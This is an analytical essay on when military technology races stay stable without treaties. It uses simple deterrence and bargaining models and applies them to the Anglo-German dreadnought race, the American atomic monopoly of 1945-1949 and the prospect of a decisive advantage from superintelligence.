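# When Military Technology Races Stay Stable Without Agreements

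## What stability without agreements means

Strategic stability is a situation in which no side gains by attacking first. American analysts developed the term in the 1950s and 1960s to describe the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the problem is older than nuclear weapons. Whenever rival states arm against each other, each has to consider whether to strike before the other does. A treaty may make a first strike less tempting, but rivals have also held back without one. Britain and Germany had no treaty limiting their battleships before 1914, and the two superpowers had none limiting their long-range missiles until 1972. In both races, the rivals went years without attacking each other because each found restraint to be in its own interest.

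Analysts understand that sort of restraint fairly well where a successful first strike would win something limited, but much less well where the first state to succeed might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. This is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and stay ahead. Some people expect such a lead from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

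### Two kinds of stability

People use "strategic stability" loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three uses, from narrowest to broadest: the absence of incentives to fire or build nuclear weapons, the absence of war between nuclear states, and peaceful and harmonious relations in general. The broader uses make stability another word for peace, so they cannot help explain peace. The narrow use is also close to what the United States and the Soviet Union meant when they first agreed on the term, in a 1990 joint statement. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) connects that statement with "first-strike stability", the part of strategic stability that concerns the technical capabilities of each side's forces.

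In the narrow sense, stability includes *crisis stability*, when neither side gains by striking first, even in a tense confrontation, and *arms-race stability*, when neither side gains by building more or newer weapons than it has. Acton treats both kinds of instability as responses to the same fear on different timescales. A government that worries about losing its weapons to a surprise attack can fire them within minutes or hours, put them on alert within days, move them over months, or build better ones over years. In August 1978, for instance, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them because two Soviet missile submarines had come unusually close to the East Coast.

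Both parts depend on *deterrence*, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker likely to lose more than it gains. Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This requires a *survivable force*, meaning weapons that an attacker cannot expect to destroy before their owner uses them. A *counterforce* attack threatens such a force by targeting the enemy's weapons and command systems to prevent or limit retaliation.

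The superpowers in the late 1960s had a good deal of crisis stability and very little arms-race stability. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) counted 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and by his figures 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. A Soviet attack could therefore have destroyed four in five of the alert weapons and still left about 440, though not all of those would have reached their targets. McNamara concluded that the Soviet Union neither had nor could acquire a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to eliminate the American retaliatory force. That same year Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist active in arms control,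 described mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live", but one that had worked (quoted in National Security Archive, 2021).

Neither side stopped building, partly because of what McNamara, in the same speech, called the "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy missile defence, he said, the Soviets would have a strong motive to enlarge their offensive force until they had cancelled the advantage (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). Treaties did not end the arms race. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) describes how both sides accepted numerical limits in 1972 and then began a far more expensive race in quality, in which the Americans paid for accuracy, stealth and speed.

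Acton's definition of arms-race instability counts only build-ups driven by fear of a first strike, so it does not cover all of the Soviet build-up, which had mixed motives. A wider definition that includes build-ups with other motives is more useful for judging whether restraint will last, because a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles threatens crisis stability regardless of why it was built.

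A state launches a *preemptive* attack because it thinks the enemy is about to strike, and a *preventive* attack because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s rested entirely on preemption, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned the same. Better warning systems and a telephone line between capitals can calm a government that fears an imminent attack, but they do very little to reassure one that expects to be relatively weaker in ten years.

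### Treaties, understandings and plain restraint

Restraint is *self-enforcing* when each side does worse by departing from it, so it lasts without a treaty, court or third party to punish a breach. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own conduct while the other's stays the same. This does not require goodwill, since two governments can detest each other and hope for each other's collapse while both prefer waiting to striking. There can also be more than one equilibrium. If one government became sure that the other was about to attack, waiting might stop being its best reply, and both could end up striking even though the weapons had not changed.

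Discussions of arms races often fail to distinguish between treaties, unwritten understandings, and restraint with no understanding behind it. Unlike a treaty, an unwritten understanding has no text or signatures, but each side knows what the other is refraining from and refrains on that condition. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (2005; first published in 1960), gives nuclear testing as an example. Both superpowers had stopped testing for some time without signing anything, and each would probably have resumed if the other had. Schelling considers the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does to be the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement. A treaty can therefore be self-enforcing too, because writing down the terms makes them clearer but leaves the incentive to comply much the same. The test moratorium lasted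 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks.

Understandings reached without a formal agreement need simple terms. Schelling noted that patrolling bombers stayed behind lines the other side could recognise. He also argued that a halt to all tests would last longer than a halt to some, because two governments choosing their own exceptions would be unlikely to pick the same ones.

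When states show restraint without any understanding between them, they do not need to read each other's signals in this way. Each refrains from attacking because of the consequences it expects. Acton argues that decisions to build survivable nuclear forces did more than anything else to secure crisis stability in the Cold War. Governments originally made those decisions unilaterally and outside any arms-control framework. A submarine that an enemy cannot find deters that enemy even if the enemy's leaders do not accept American deterrence theory, as many Soviet leaders apparently did not.

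There are serious arguments against relying on stability without agreements. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, the Russian arms-control scholar Alexey Arbatov (2019) argues that deterrence supports security only when combined with negotiated limits. Without them, he argues, it endlessly feeds the arms race and brings the great powers to the brink of war in any serious crisis. *Стабильная стратегичность* ("Stable Strategicness"), an article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs, likewise argues that lasting coexistence requires legally binding limits, in addition to knowing and avoiding a rival's real red lines. The record of the 1960s supports Arbatov's claim about the arms race. It supports his claim about crises less clearly, since a survivable force removes much of the reason to shoot first, with or without a treaty.

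### When a strike pays

A small model makes the incentives exact. Suppose a state is considering a strike on a rival who will wait. Let *s* be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *V* the gain if it does, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. Count the result of waiting as 0. The expected value of striking is then

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D*

and this is greater than 0 only if

*s* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

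If *V* = 10 and *D* = 100, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. These numbers, like all those that follow, are illustrative; nobody has measured the real values. A state with an even chance of disarming its rival expects 5 − 50 = −45 from a strike, so it waits. At *s* = 0.95 it expects 9.5 − 5 = +4.5, so striking is better than waiting. When both states are below their thresholds and neither expects an attack, waiting is each one's best reply to the other's waiting, and this equilibrium requires no agreement.

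The model simplifies one that Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, presented in December 1960. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) also included *q*, the chance that each side assigns to an attack by the other. The formula above sets *q* at zero, and Schelling's work on surprise attack concerns what happens when it is not. Ellsberg stressed that even when *q* is zero, nuclear weapons on both sides do not guarantee deterrence. He cited his colleague Albert Wohlstetter's warning that a surprise attack might cripple the American force so badly that its retaliation would do less harm than Russians had suffered in past wars.

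If the prize grows to *V* = 1,000 while *D* stays at 100, the threshold falls to 100/1,100, or about 0.09. A state with a one-in-ten chance of disarming its rival then expects 100 − 90 = +10, so it strikes, although it will probably fail and suffer the full retaliation. To bring the threshold back to 0.91, the retaliation would have to grow a hundredfold as well, but a country can suffer only so much damage.

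A decisive advantage can lower the threshold to 0.09 even if no government would value a prize at ten times the destruction of its own country. If the new weapon also shields its owner, so that *D* drops from 100 to 1 while *V* stays at 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The threshold also falls if the rival will win the prize unless someone stops it, because waiting is then no longer worth 0. If the state expects to lose 90 by waiting, a strike only has to be better than −90, and the threshold is (100 − 90)/110, also about 0.09. This last case seems the most worrying, because even a state without greed could have a threshold this low if it believed its rival was about to win the prize.

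Gavin objects to this way of thinking. He argues that Schelling and other early strategists located the danger of war in weapons, whereas most historians now trace the First World War, the strategists' favourite warning, to a deliberate political process. Acton replies that the narrow concept concerns what happens once states are already close to war, and was never a theory of why they quarrel. Politics enters the model through *V* and the value of waiting, so Gavin's argument bears on which quantities change most in practice but does not change the arithmetic. Ellsberg modestly offered his own version as "a machine for asking useful questions".

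### The four conditions

How reliable this kind of restraint is depends on four conditions: the ability to retaliate after an attack, comparable stakes, technological change slow enough to respond to, and visibility of the rival's progress. The first two affect the sizes of *s*, *V* and *D*, while the last two affect whether fixed, known values describe the race fairly.

**Survivable retaliation** keeps *s* low and *D* high, but more weapons do not always provide it. Ellsberg considered a plan to put slow-reacting missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them, so they would barely reduce the Soviet chance of success, but they would all be available for an American first strike. The plan would therefore give Soviet leaders more reason to fear an attack and hardly any more reason to fear retaliation. Missiles on submarines, by contrast, could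 survive a Soviet strike without adding much to an American one.

**Comparable stakes** let one calculation cover both sides. Suppose two states each have a 0.6 chance of disarming the other and would each suffer 100 from retaliation, but the first would gain 10 from success and the second 100. The first has a threshold of 0.91 and expects −34 from a strike, while the second has a threshold of 0.5 and expects +20, so identical arsenals deter only the first. Acton reports that much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as integral to strategic stability, and therefore doubts that the concept fits relations between China and the United States. That is probably too strict, because states with unequal stakes can still be restrained if each one's chance of disarming the other stays below its own threshold. However, both thresholds then have to be checked, and the state with less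 to lose may not reveal this.

**Change slow enough to answer** supports the assumption that the values stay constant while a government responds to them. Ellsberg proposed the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking as a measure of how large a disturbance deterrence can withstand. With *V* = 10, *D* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, the gap is 45. If new technology raised *s* by 0.05 a year, striking would become better than waiting after about eight years, which is long enough to put missiles to sea. Schelling similarly explained the calm American response to Sputnik, the first satellite, by arguing that existing arms gave so much security that no single achievement could quite upset the balance. A decisive prize shortens the time. With *V* = 1,000 and *s* = 0.05, the gap is again 45, but the same yearly rise closes it in under a year because each increase in *s* now adds ten times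 as much to the value of striking. A government that can see its rival's *s* rising faster than it can respond has a motive for preventive attack, even if the rival does not currently intend to strike.

**Visibility of the rival's progress** supports the assumption that both sides know the values. A state that believes its chance of success is 0.95 when it is really 0.5 will strike expecting +4.5, when the strike actually has an expected value of −45. Ignorance can also lead states to build more weapons. Schelling imagined two states that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if they can count each other's missiles, but otherwise each may feel obliged to build without limit for fear of falling behind. However, the evidence that would reassure a rival can also reveal where to aim. A government can disclose how many missiles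 it has much more safely than where they are, but for weapons at fixed sites it may be hard to prove the number without giving away the locations.

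## The dreadnought race, 1906 to 1912

Something other than a second-strike capability must have restrained Britain and Germany in their battleship race, since a fleet sunk in harbour cannot hit back.

### A nearly equal start

The Royal Navy laid down HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906. It carried more heavy guns than any earlier battleship, and its steam turbines made it fast. Older battleships suddenly had little military value, and Britain, which aimed to keep a navy as large as the next two combined, had the most of them. Sondhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design wiped out Britain's existing advantage. Germany also lost, since about 25 of the 30 battleships it had built or begun by the end of 1907 were of the older type. But it could now compete with Britain from close to an equal start.

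The table, based on Sondhaus's list, gives the number of new capital ships in each year's programme and the running totals. Capital ships here are dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, which were faster than dreadnoughts but more lightly armoured.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–7 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1907–8 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
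| 1908–9 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 27 | 17 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 21 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 23 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 26 |

The British figure for 1909–10 includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The German figures leave out the *Blücher*, a hybrid that only the British counted as a battlecruiser.

By the 1908–9 programme, Germany had authorised three ships for every four British ones. This was partly because the Liberal government that took office in December 1905 had cut Britain's yearly programme from four ships to two to free money for social programmes. The totals also made Germany look stronger than it yet was, since at the end of March 1909 Britain had five of the new ships in service and Germany had none.

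### A deterrent that an enemy could sink in harbour

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German Imperial Naval Office, had begun the build-up with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. Many naval strategists of the time believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle. Tirpitz reasoned that once Germany reached that ratio, Britain could not attack without risking the command of the sea on which its food imports depended. Even if Britain won, it might lose so many ships that France or Russia could take advantage. Tirpitz also meant this "risk fleet" to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

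In the earlier model, a larger German fleet would lower *s*, Britain's chance of disarming Germany, and raise *D*, the damage Britain would suffer in the attempt. But unlike missile submarines, the risk fleet had to do all of that damage during the first battle, while its ships were still afloat. If the Royal Navy caught it at anchor, *D* would be close to zero.

The plan was therefore most dangerous while it was incomplete. Until the fleet reached two-thirds of British strength, *s* was high, and each new German ship gave Britain a reason to launch a preventive attack sooner rather than later. Tirpitz understood this, so he asked the German parliament, the Reichstag, for the fleet in instalments, stayed vague about its final size, and wanted no negotiations with Britain until it was finished. German leaders worried about a "Copenhagen", a repeat of the British attack of 1807 that had cost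 Denmark its fleet. In December 1904 rumours of a British attack were strong enough that the German ambassador to London had to reassure the Kaiser in person.

Britain never attacked to stop the German naval buildup. At first its planners were more concerned with France and Russia, and they began to treat the German fleet as a threat to British security only in 1906. After that, I think Britain held back mainly because waiting carried little risk. A capital ship usually took two to three years to build, so a government that saw its lead shrinking had time to order more ships of its own. An attack would have meant war with Germany, which had the strongest army in Europe, when Britain could keep its lead by building ships.

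This depended on knowing what Germany was building, and in 1909 the British were not sure. German yards had begun gathering materials early for two ships of the next programme, and British ministers suspected a secret acceleration. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, assumed that Germany would have 17 capital ships by the spring of 1912, and the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, assumed 21. Tirpitz waited until March 1909 to tell a Reichstag committee that Germany would have 13, and not until late 1912. By Sondhaus's completion dates, Germany had nine at the end of March 1912 and Britain had 15. The acceleration amounted to one ship, the *Oldenburg*, which a yard had laid down a month early.

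The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had proposed that naval attachés from each country inspect the other's shipyards. Germany had little objection to revealing how many ships it was building, but it refused. Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of the latest designs, which inspectors would almost certainly have seen while counting the ships. So Britain prepared for the worst and authorised eight ships instead of the four that part of the cabinet had wanted. Bad information made the race considerably larger, though it did not lead to an attack.

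### Why Germany slowed down

The eight ships settled the contest. By the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 capital ships built or under construction to Germany's 17, which met the Admiralty's new standard of a 60 per cent lead. Tirpitz had already told a colleague in May 1909 that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations.

The race also strained both countries' finances. The German naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million in 1908–9, when Britain was spending £35.2 million. The chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, paid for the new British ships and for social programmes with a budget that took three-quarters of the extra tax from the richest tenth of the population. It passed in April 1910, after a constitutional fight with the House of Lords. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, also proposed new taxes, but the Reichstag rejected them in June 1909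 and he resigned the next month. From 1912, Russia's military expansion drew German spending back towards the army.

Some of the slowdown was already scheduled in Germany's 1908 navy law, which provided for four ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Tirpitz had intended to make up the difference with another law, but the 1912 law did not restore the rate of four a year. Only Germany slowed down, as Britain kept ordering five ships a year until the war.

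Germany's risk fleet also lost much of its purpose. It was meant to deter Britain by making an attack on it too damaging, but in 1912 Britain decided to drop the idea of a decisive battle and rely on a blockade, according to a companion article in 1914-1918-online. Britain then no longer needed to attack the German fleet.

None of this required an agreement, though both governments sought one. By the end of 1909 Tirpitz had conceded a ratio of 15 British ships to 10 German, but the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10. Sondhaus concludes that the race would probably have ended if numbers had been the only issue. But the new German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a British promise of neutrality in return, which would have undone Britain's understandings with France and Russia. The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, met the same difficulty when he went to Berlin in February 1912.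 Britain saw little point in making concessions for a superiority it already had, and Tirpitz could block any terms he disliked.

Winston Churchill, who by then headed the Admiralty, kept proposing that both sides pause building. Maurer (2014) considers this a remarkable and persistent attempt to halt the competition, while 1914-1918-online dismisses the proposed "naval holidays" as propaganda. The German government still thought the idea was nonsense in the spring of 1914.

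This was mostly a German defeat rather than arms-race stability. Germany had little to gain from more ships because Britain would answer each one, but Britain evidently still saw a gain in building. The defeat was also less severe than it sounds. 1914-1918-online counts 45 British and 26 German capital ships in service or under construction when war broke out, so Germany had 58 per cent of British strength, not very far below the two-thirds that Tirpitz considered enough for an even fight. German leaders do not seem to have trusted Tirpitz's rule, since they hesitated to use the fleet in 1914 because it was outnumbered.

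Germany could safely lose this race because its security rested on its army. Having the weaker navy meant giving up a bid for world power, but it did not let Britain dominate the country. A government that expected the winner to dominate it permanently would have had much less reason to accept a ratio of 10 to 16. Britain was closer to that position, since an island that imported most of its food could not risk having the weaker navy, and Britain would not stop building.

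War came two years later through a crisis in the Balkans and the continental alliances rather than through the naval race. Sondhaus argues that Britain's determination to win the race made war inevitable. That seems too strong, because his evidence covers 1908 to 1910, not the decisions of July 1914. 1914-1918-online more cautiously claims that the race did not cause the decision for war, but that losing it fed a panic among German leaders about their country's place in the world, which made them more willing to take risks. In the foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), the defence scholar Phillip Karber concludes that Britain won the battleship competition and got the war anyway. The case cannot show whether the restraint at sea would have lasted, because the war cut it short. But the war does not prove that the restraint failed, since neither side opened with a surprise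 attack on the other's fleet.

### When a stronger offence leaves states better off

Britain kept the peace at sea by building enough warships to make attacking it unattractive, which was expensive. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe dispute part of the view, held by many scholars, that such costs and the risk of war always grow as attack becomes easier relative to defence.

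Their model has two identical states, each with resources of 1 per period. Each state chooses how much to spend on arms and consumes the rest. Each then sees the other's arms and decides whether to attack. If neither does, they split whatever is in dispute and the game repeats. If there is a war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and never needs arms again. When an attacker has arms *x* and a defender has arms *y*, the attacker wins with probability

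*mx* / (*mx* + *y*)

where *m* measures the advantage of the offence. At *m* = 1 equal forces have equal chances. At *m* = 3 a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance, and at *m* = 1/3 the attacker does. Tirpitz's two-thirds rule amounts to *m* = 2/3, a mild advantage for the defender.

Some illustrative numbers make the argument easier to follow. Let the matters in dispute be worth 0.8 per period, let a conquered country be worth as much to the winner as its own, let a war cost the winner 0.3 per period, and let each period count half as much as the one before. Permanent peace with arms *a* is then worth 2.8 − 2*a* to each state, and victory is worth 3. Peace holds if no attacker can do better by choosing some other level of arms *x*, that is, if for every *x*

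2.8 − 2*a* ≥ 1 − *x* + 3*mx* / (*mx* + *a*).

Solving for the lowest *a* that keeps the peace, or for the arms each side chooses when nothing can keep it, gives these results:

| Offensive advantage *m* | Outcome | Arms of each state | Average value per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Peace | 0.06 | 2.67 |
| 3/4 | Peace, only just | 0.36 | 2.08 |
| 1 | War | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | War | 0.56 | 1.94 |
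| 9 | War | 0.27 | 2.23 |

When defence is strong, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace takes little military spending. As *m* rises, an attacker with the same forces wins more often, so each state has to hold more arms to deter the other. Welfare falls, as the usual view predicts. The arms burden also makes victory more tempting, because victory would end it. Above *m* = 3/4 in this example, no level of arms deters an attack, and war is the only outcome.

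From there the usual view is wrong. In a war, each state adds arms until another unit costs as much as it adds to the expected value of fighting. That level of arms is 3*m*/(1 + *m*)², which is largest at *m* = 1, where neither attack nor defence has an advantage and the balance of forces matters most. At *m* = 9, an attacker with equal forces wins nine times in ten, so the outcome depends mainly on who gets to attack, and extra arms change little. Both states therefore spend less, and welfare rises again.

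In a fuller version of the model, wars also get shorter as *m* rises. A war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1). The expected number of operations falls from two at *m* = 1 to about 1.1 at *m* = 9, and the cost of the war falls with it. Bressler and colleagues illustrate both effects with Napoleon, who invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and reached Vienna in just over two months. In 1812 he raised 685,000 men to invade Russia, where distance and poor supplies favoured the defender, and lost most of them.

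Welfare is thus U-shaped, highest when defence is strong, second highest when offence is strong, and lowest in between. The 2024 version of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* keeps that ranking. A large enough jump in offensive advantage can even leave states better off than a heavily armed peace, as the table shows with the rise from 2.08 to 2.23.

I am wary of taking much comfort from this. The 2.23 averages 3.73 for the winner and 0.73 for the loser, which no longer exists. The calculation also assumes that the two states keep the peace whenever they can, although for *m* above 1 the model allows both to attack simply because each expects the other to. Governments have also often overrated the offence, as Bressler and colleagues warn, citing Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914.

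The model helps explain why the naval race cost so much. If Tirpitz's rule was roughly right, the naval balance in the North Sea was near the middle of the range, where one more ship makes the most difference. The model fits less well in other respects, since Britain and Germany were not identical and each had other rivals.

The U-shape has one exception. If war is so destructive that even certain victory is worth less than peace, neither state attacks at any value of *m*, and neither needs to arm to prevent an attack. In the example, this happens once the winner's losses from war exceed 0.9 per period. Battleships never came close to meeting this condition, which Bressler and colleagues call "Pyrrhic victory." They suggest that nuclear weapons may now meet it for much of the world, provided that both sides could still retaliate after being attacked.

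## Preventive attack on a rising rival, 1945 to 2026

From July 1945 to August 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American leaders expected it to build the bomb eventually and expected to be worse off once it had, which gave them the standard motive for a preventive attack. Many people at the time thought the American lead was decisive, but the United States never used it to start a war.

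### How large the American lead was

The United States had very few nuclear weapons for most of its four-year monopoly. The figures below come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Bombers able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | No figure |
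| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 30–35 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 30–35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 30–35 until mid-year |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | More, as new types entered service |

The United States could not have quickly used even the 50 bombs it had in 1948. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one, and all the assembly teams together could ready two a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. The Soviet Union could have expanded its army from 175 divisions to 320 in 30 days.

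The B-29, the only nuclear bomber until mid-1948, could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. Its crews had no fighter escort and little detailed information about where to aim. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. In 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to be effective.

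About a month after Hiroshima, army air planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949. LeMay's first war plan, in March 1949, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare.

On land the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1948 the United States had 114,550 army and air force personnel in Germany, but their main combat units made up only two divisions, which were on occupation duty. In March 1949 the British estimated that all the Western forces could field about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. In November 1948 President Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy paper estimating that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some analysts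 thought two months would be enough. Several of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues convincingly that Western Europe was indefensible even by corrected estimates.

American war plans therefore began with Allied troops retreating to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet industry. The bombing would be slow because there were few bombs. The planners did not expect the bombing to win the war. The United States would still have had to raise a large army and either retake Europe or threaten Russia directly, much as it had done against Germany.

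The Soviet Union could retaliate against American allies, though not against American cities. In the terms of the first model, the chance of disarming the rival (*s*) was low because no plan was likely to disarm the Red Army. The damage from retaliation (*D*) was high because it included the loss of Western Europe.

### Advocates and refusals

Even so, support for striking first was common. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in postwar planning, although its advocates were often cryptic because it clashed with an American ideal of never striking first. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wrote that attack would be the only general means of defence in atomic war.

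The most famous civilian advocate was the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014), he saw the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. He concluded that the only defensible policy was to attack immediately.

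Truman planned for nuclear war but did not plan to start one. He kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime, told few people how many there were, and hoped for a while that an international body might take control of them. In September 1948 he approved NSC 30, which required the country to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively. He told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them again, but that he would if necessary.

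The US government openly rejected preventive war after its atomic monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the idea. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. That same day, Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. According to Field, both Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, seriously considered preventive war, but neither was prepared to approve an unprovoked surprise attack.

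### Why the United States held back

At least four things could explain the restraint: too few bombs, the Red Army, moral and domestic limits, and a belief that there was still plenty of time. All of them fit the years of monopoly, so it is impossible to tell from those years alone which mattered most. The years just afterwards help because some of the reasons for restraint disappeared but the restraint continued.

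At first, the United States thought it had time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The mistake probably contributed to American inaction, because a government that expects its lead to last four more years has little reason to decide on war now. After the test, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by some time between mid-1954 and the end of 1955, and that an attack with about that many might knock the United States out of a war. This gave the government a new deadline for a preventive attack, but it did not attack before then either.

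The shortage of bombs ended more gradually. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand, while the Soviet Union still had relatively few and no good way to deliver most of them to American targets. If the shortage had been the main obstacle to a preventive attack, the early 1950s should have been the most dangerous period.

That leaves the Red Army and the objection to striking first, which are much harder to separate because both lasted. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of April 1950, relied on both. It estimated that an atomic attack would not by itself make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman had a moral objection to striking first, but not to the weapon itself, which he had used in 1945 and was willing to use again in a war that had already begun.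 There were also domestic limits, because the country had sent most of its wartime army home and would have had to call it back to fight a war it had chosen to start.

During the American nuclear monopoly, the Red Army probably did more than moral objections to deter a preventive attack, because its strength meant officials never had to choose between their principles and an easy victory. No one can say what they would have done if military planners had expected to disarm the Soviet Union in a week with few losses.

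The American nuclear monopoly apparently made Soviet leaders cautious. They dropped a request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew their troops from Iran in the spring of 1946 and stopped pressing their demand for control of the Turkish Straits. In June 1948 they cut the land routes between western Germany and Berlin, but when the Western powers supplied the city by air, they accepted failure and did not escalate. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of an American nuclear attack, but acknowledges little direct evidence of such reasoning in the Berlin decisions.

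The American lead was not a decisive strategic advantage by this report's definition. It could not prevent the blockade or push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, and it lasted only four years.

### Why a rising state cannot promise to stay modest

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should always be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives one reason why they may not reach it. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing binds it to them once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now, while its chances of winning are better. Economists and political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

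A simple model shows when the problem leads to war. In the model, the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, is 1, and whoever wins a war takes all of it. The declining side would win a war now with probability *p* and would lose *c* in the fighting, so an attack is worth *p* − *c*.

If it waits, its chance of winning will soon fall by *x*, to *p* − *x*. Let *d* be the weight on the future, meaning the share of the total value that lies after the fall, so that 1 − *d* lies before it. Until the fall, the most the rising side can offer is everything, which is worth 1 − *d*. Afterwards the rising side could fight and expect 1 − (*p* − *x*) − *k*, where *k* is its own war cost. It will never settle for less than that, so it will leave its rival at most *p* − *x* + *k*. The declining side therefore attacks if

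*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p* − *x* + *k*).

The right-hand side is already the most favourable peace the rising side can credibly offer. The three cases below use *p* = 0.8, *d* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.1.

| Fall in the chance of winning, *x* | Cost of war, *c* | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.335 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | Wait |
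| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.335 | Wait |

When nearly all the value lies in the future, so that *d* is close to 1, the condition reduces to *x* > *c* + *k*. The declining side attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined war costs. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a more general version, in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the sides would save by avoiding a fight. In the example, with *c* = 0.1, the critical fall is about 0.22.

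Both governments in this model have accurate information, including about the odds, and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon also points out that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914, for instance, worried that a stronger Russia would be able to coerce Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, even if it never invaded. A Russian promise not to do so would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this reasoning made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the First World War by itself.

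The timing of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the fall is still 0.6 and the cost 0.1, but the shift is far enough away that *d* is only 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, slightly more than the 0.70 from attacking. But waiting is worth this much only if the rising side gives up everything in dispute until the shift, which few governments would do.

The situation is much worse when the rival is on the way to a decisive strategic advantage. The rival's success would cut the other side's chance of winning a later war to zero, so *x* = 0.8. Waiting is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and attacking is better than waiting if the cost of war is below 0.655. A war cost of 0.5 was enough to prevent an attack when *x* was 0.6, but it is not enough here.

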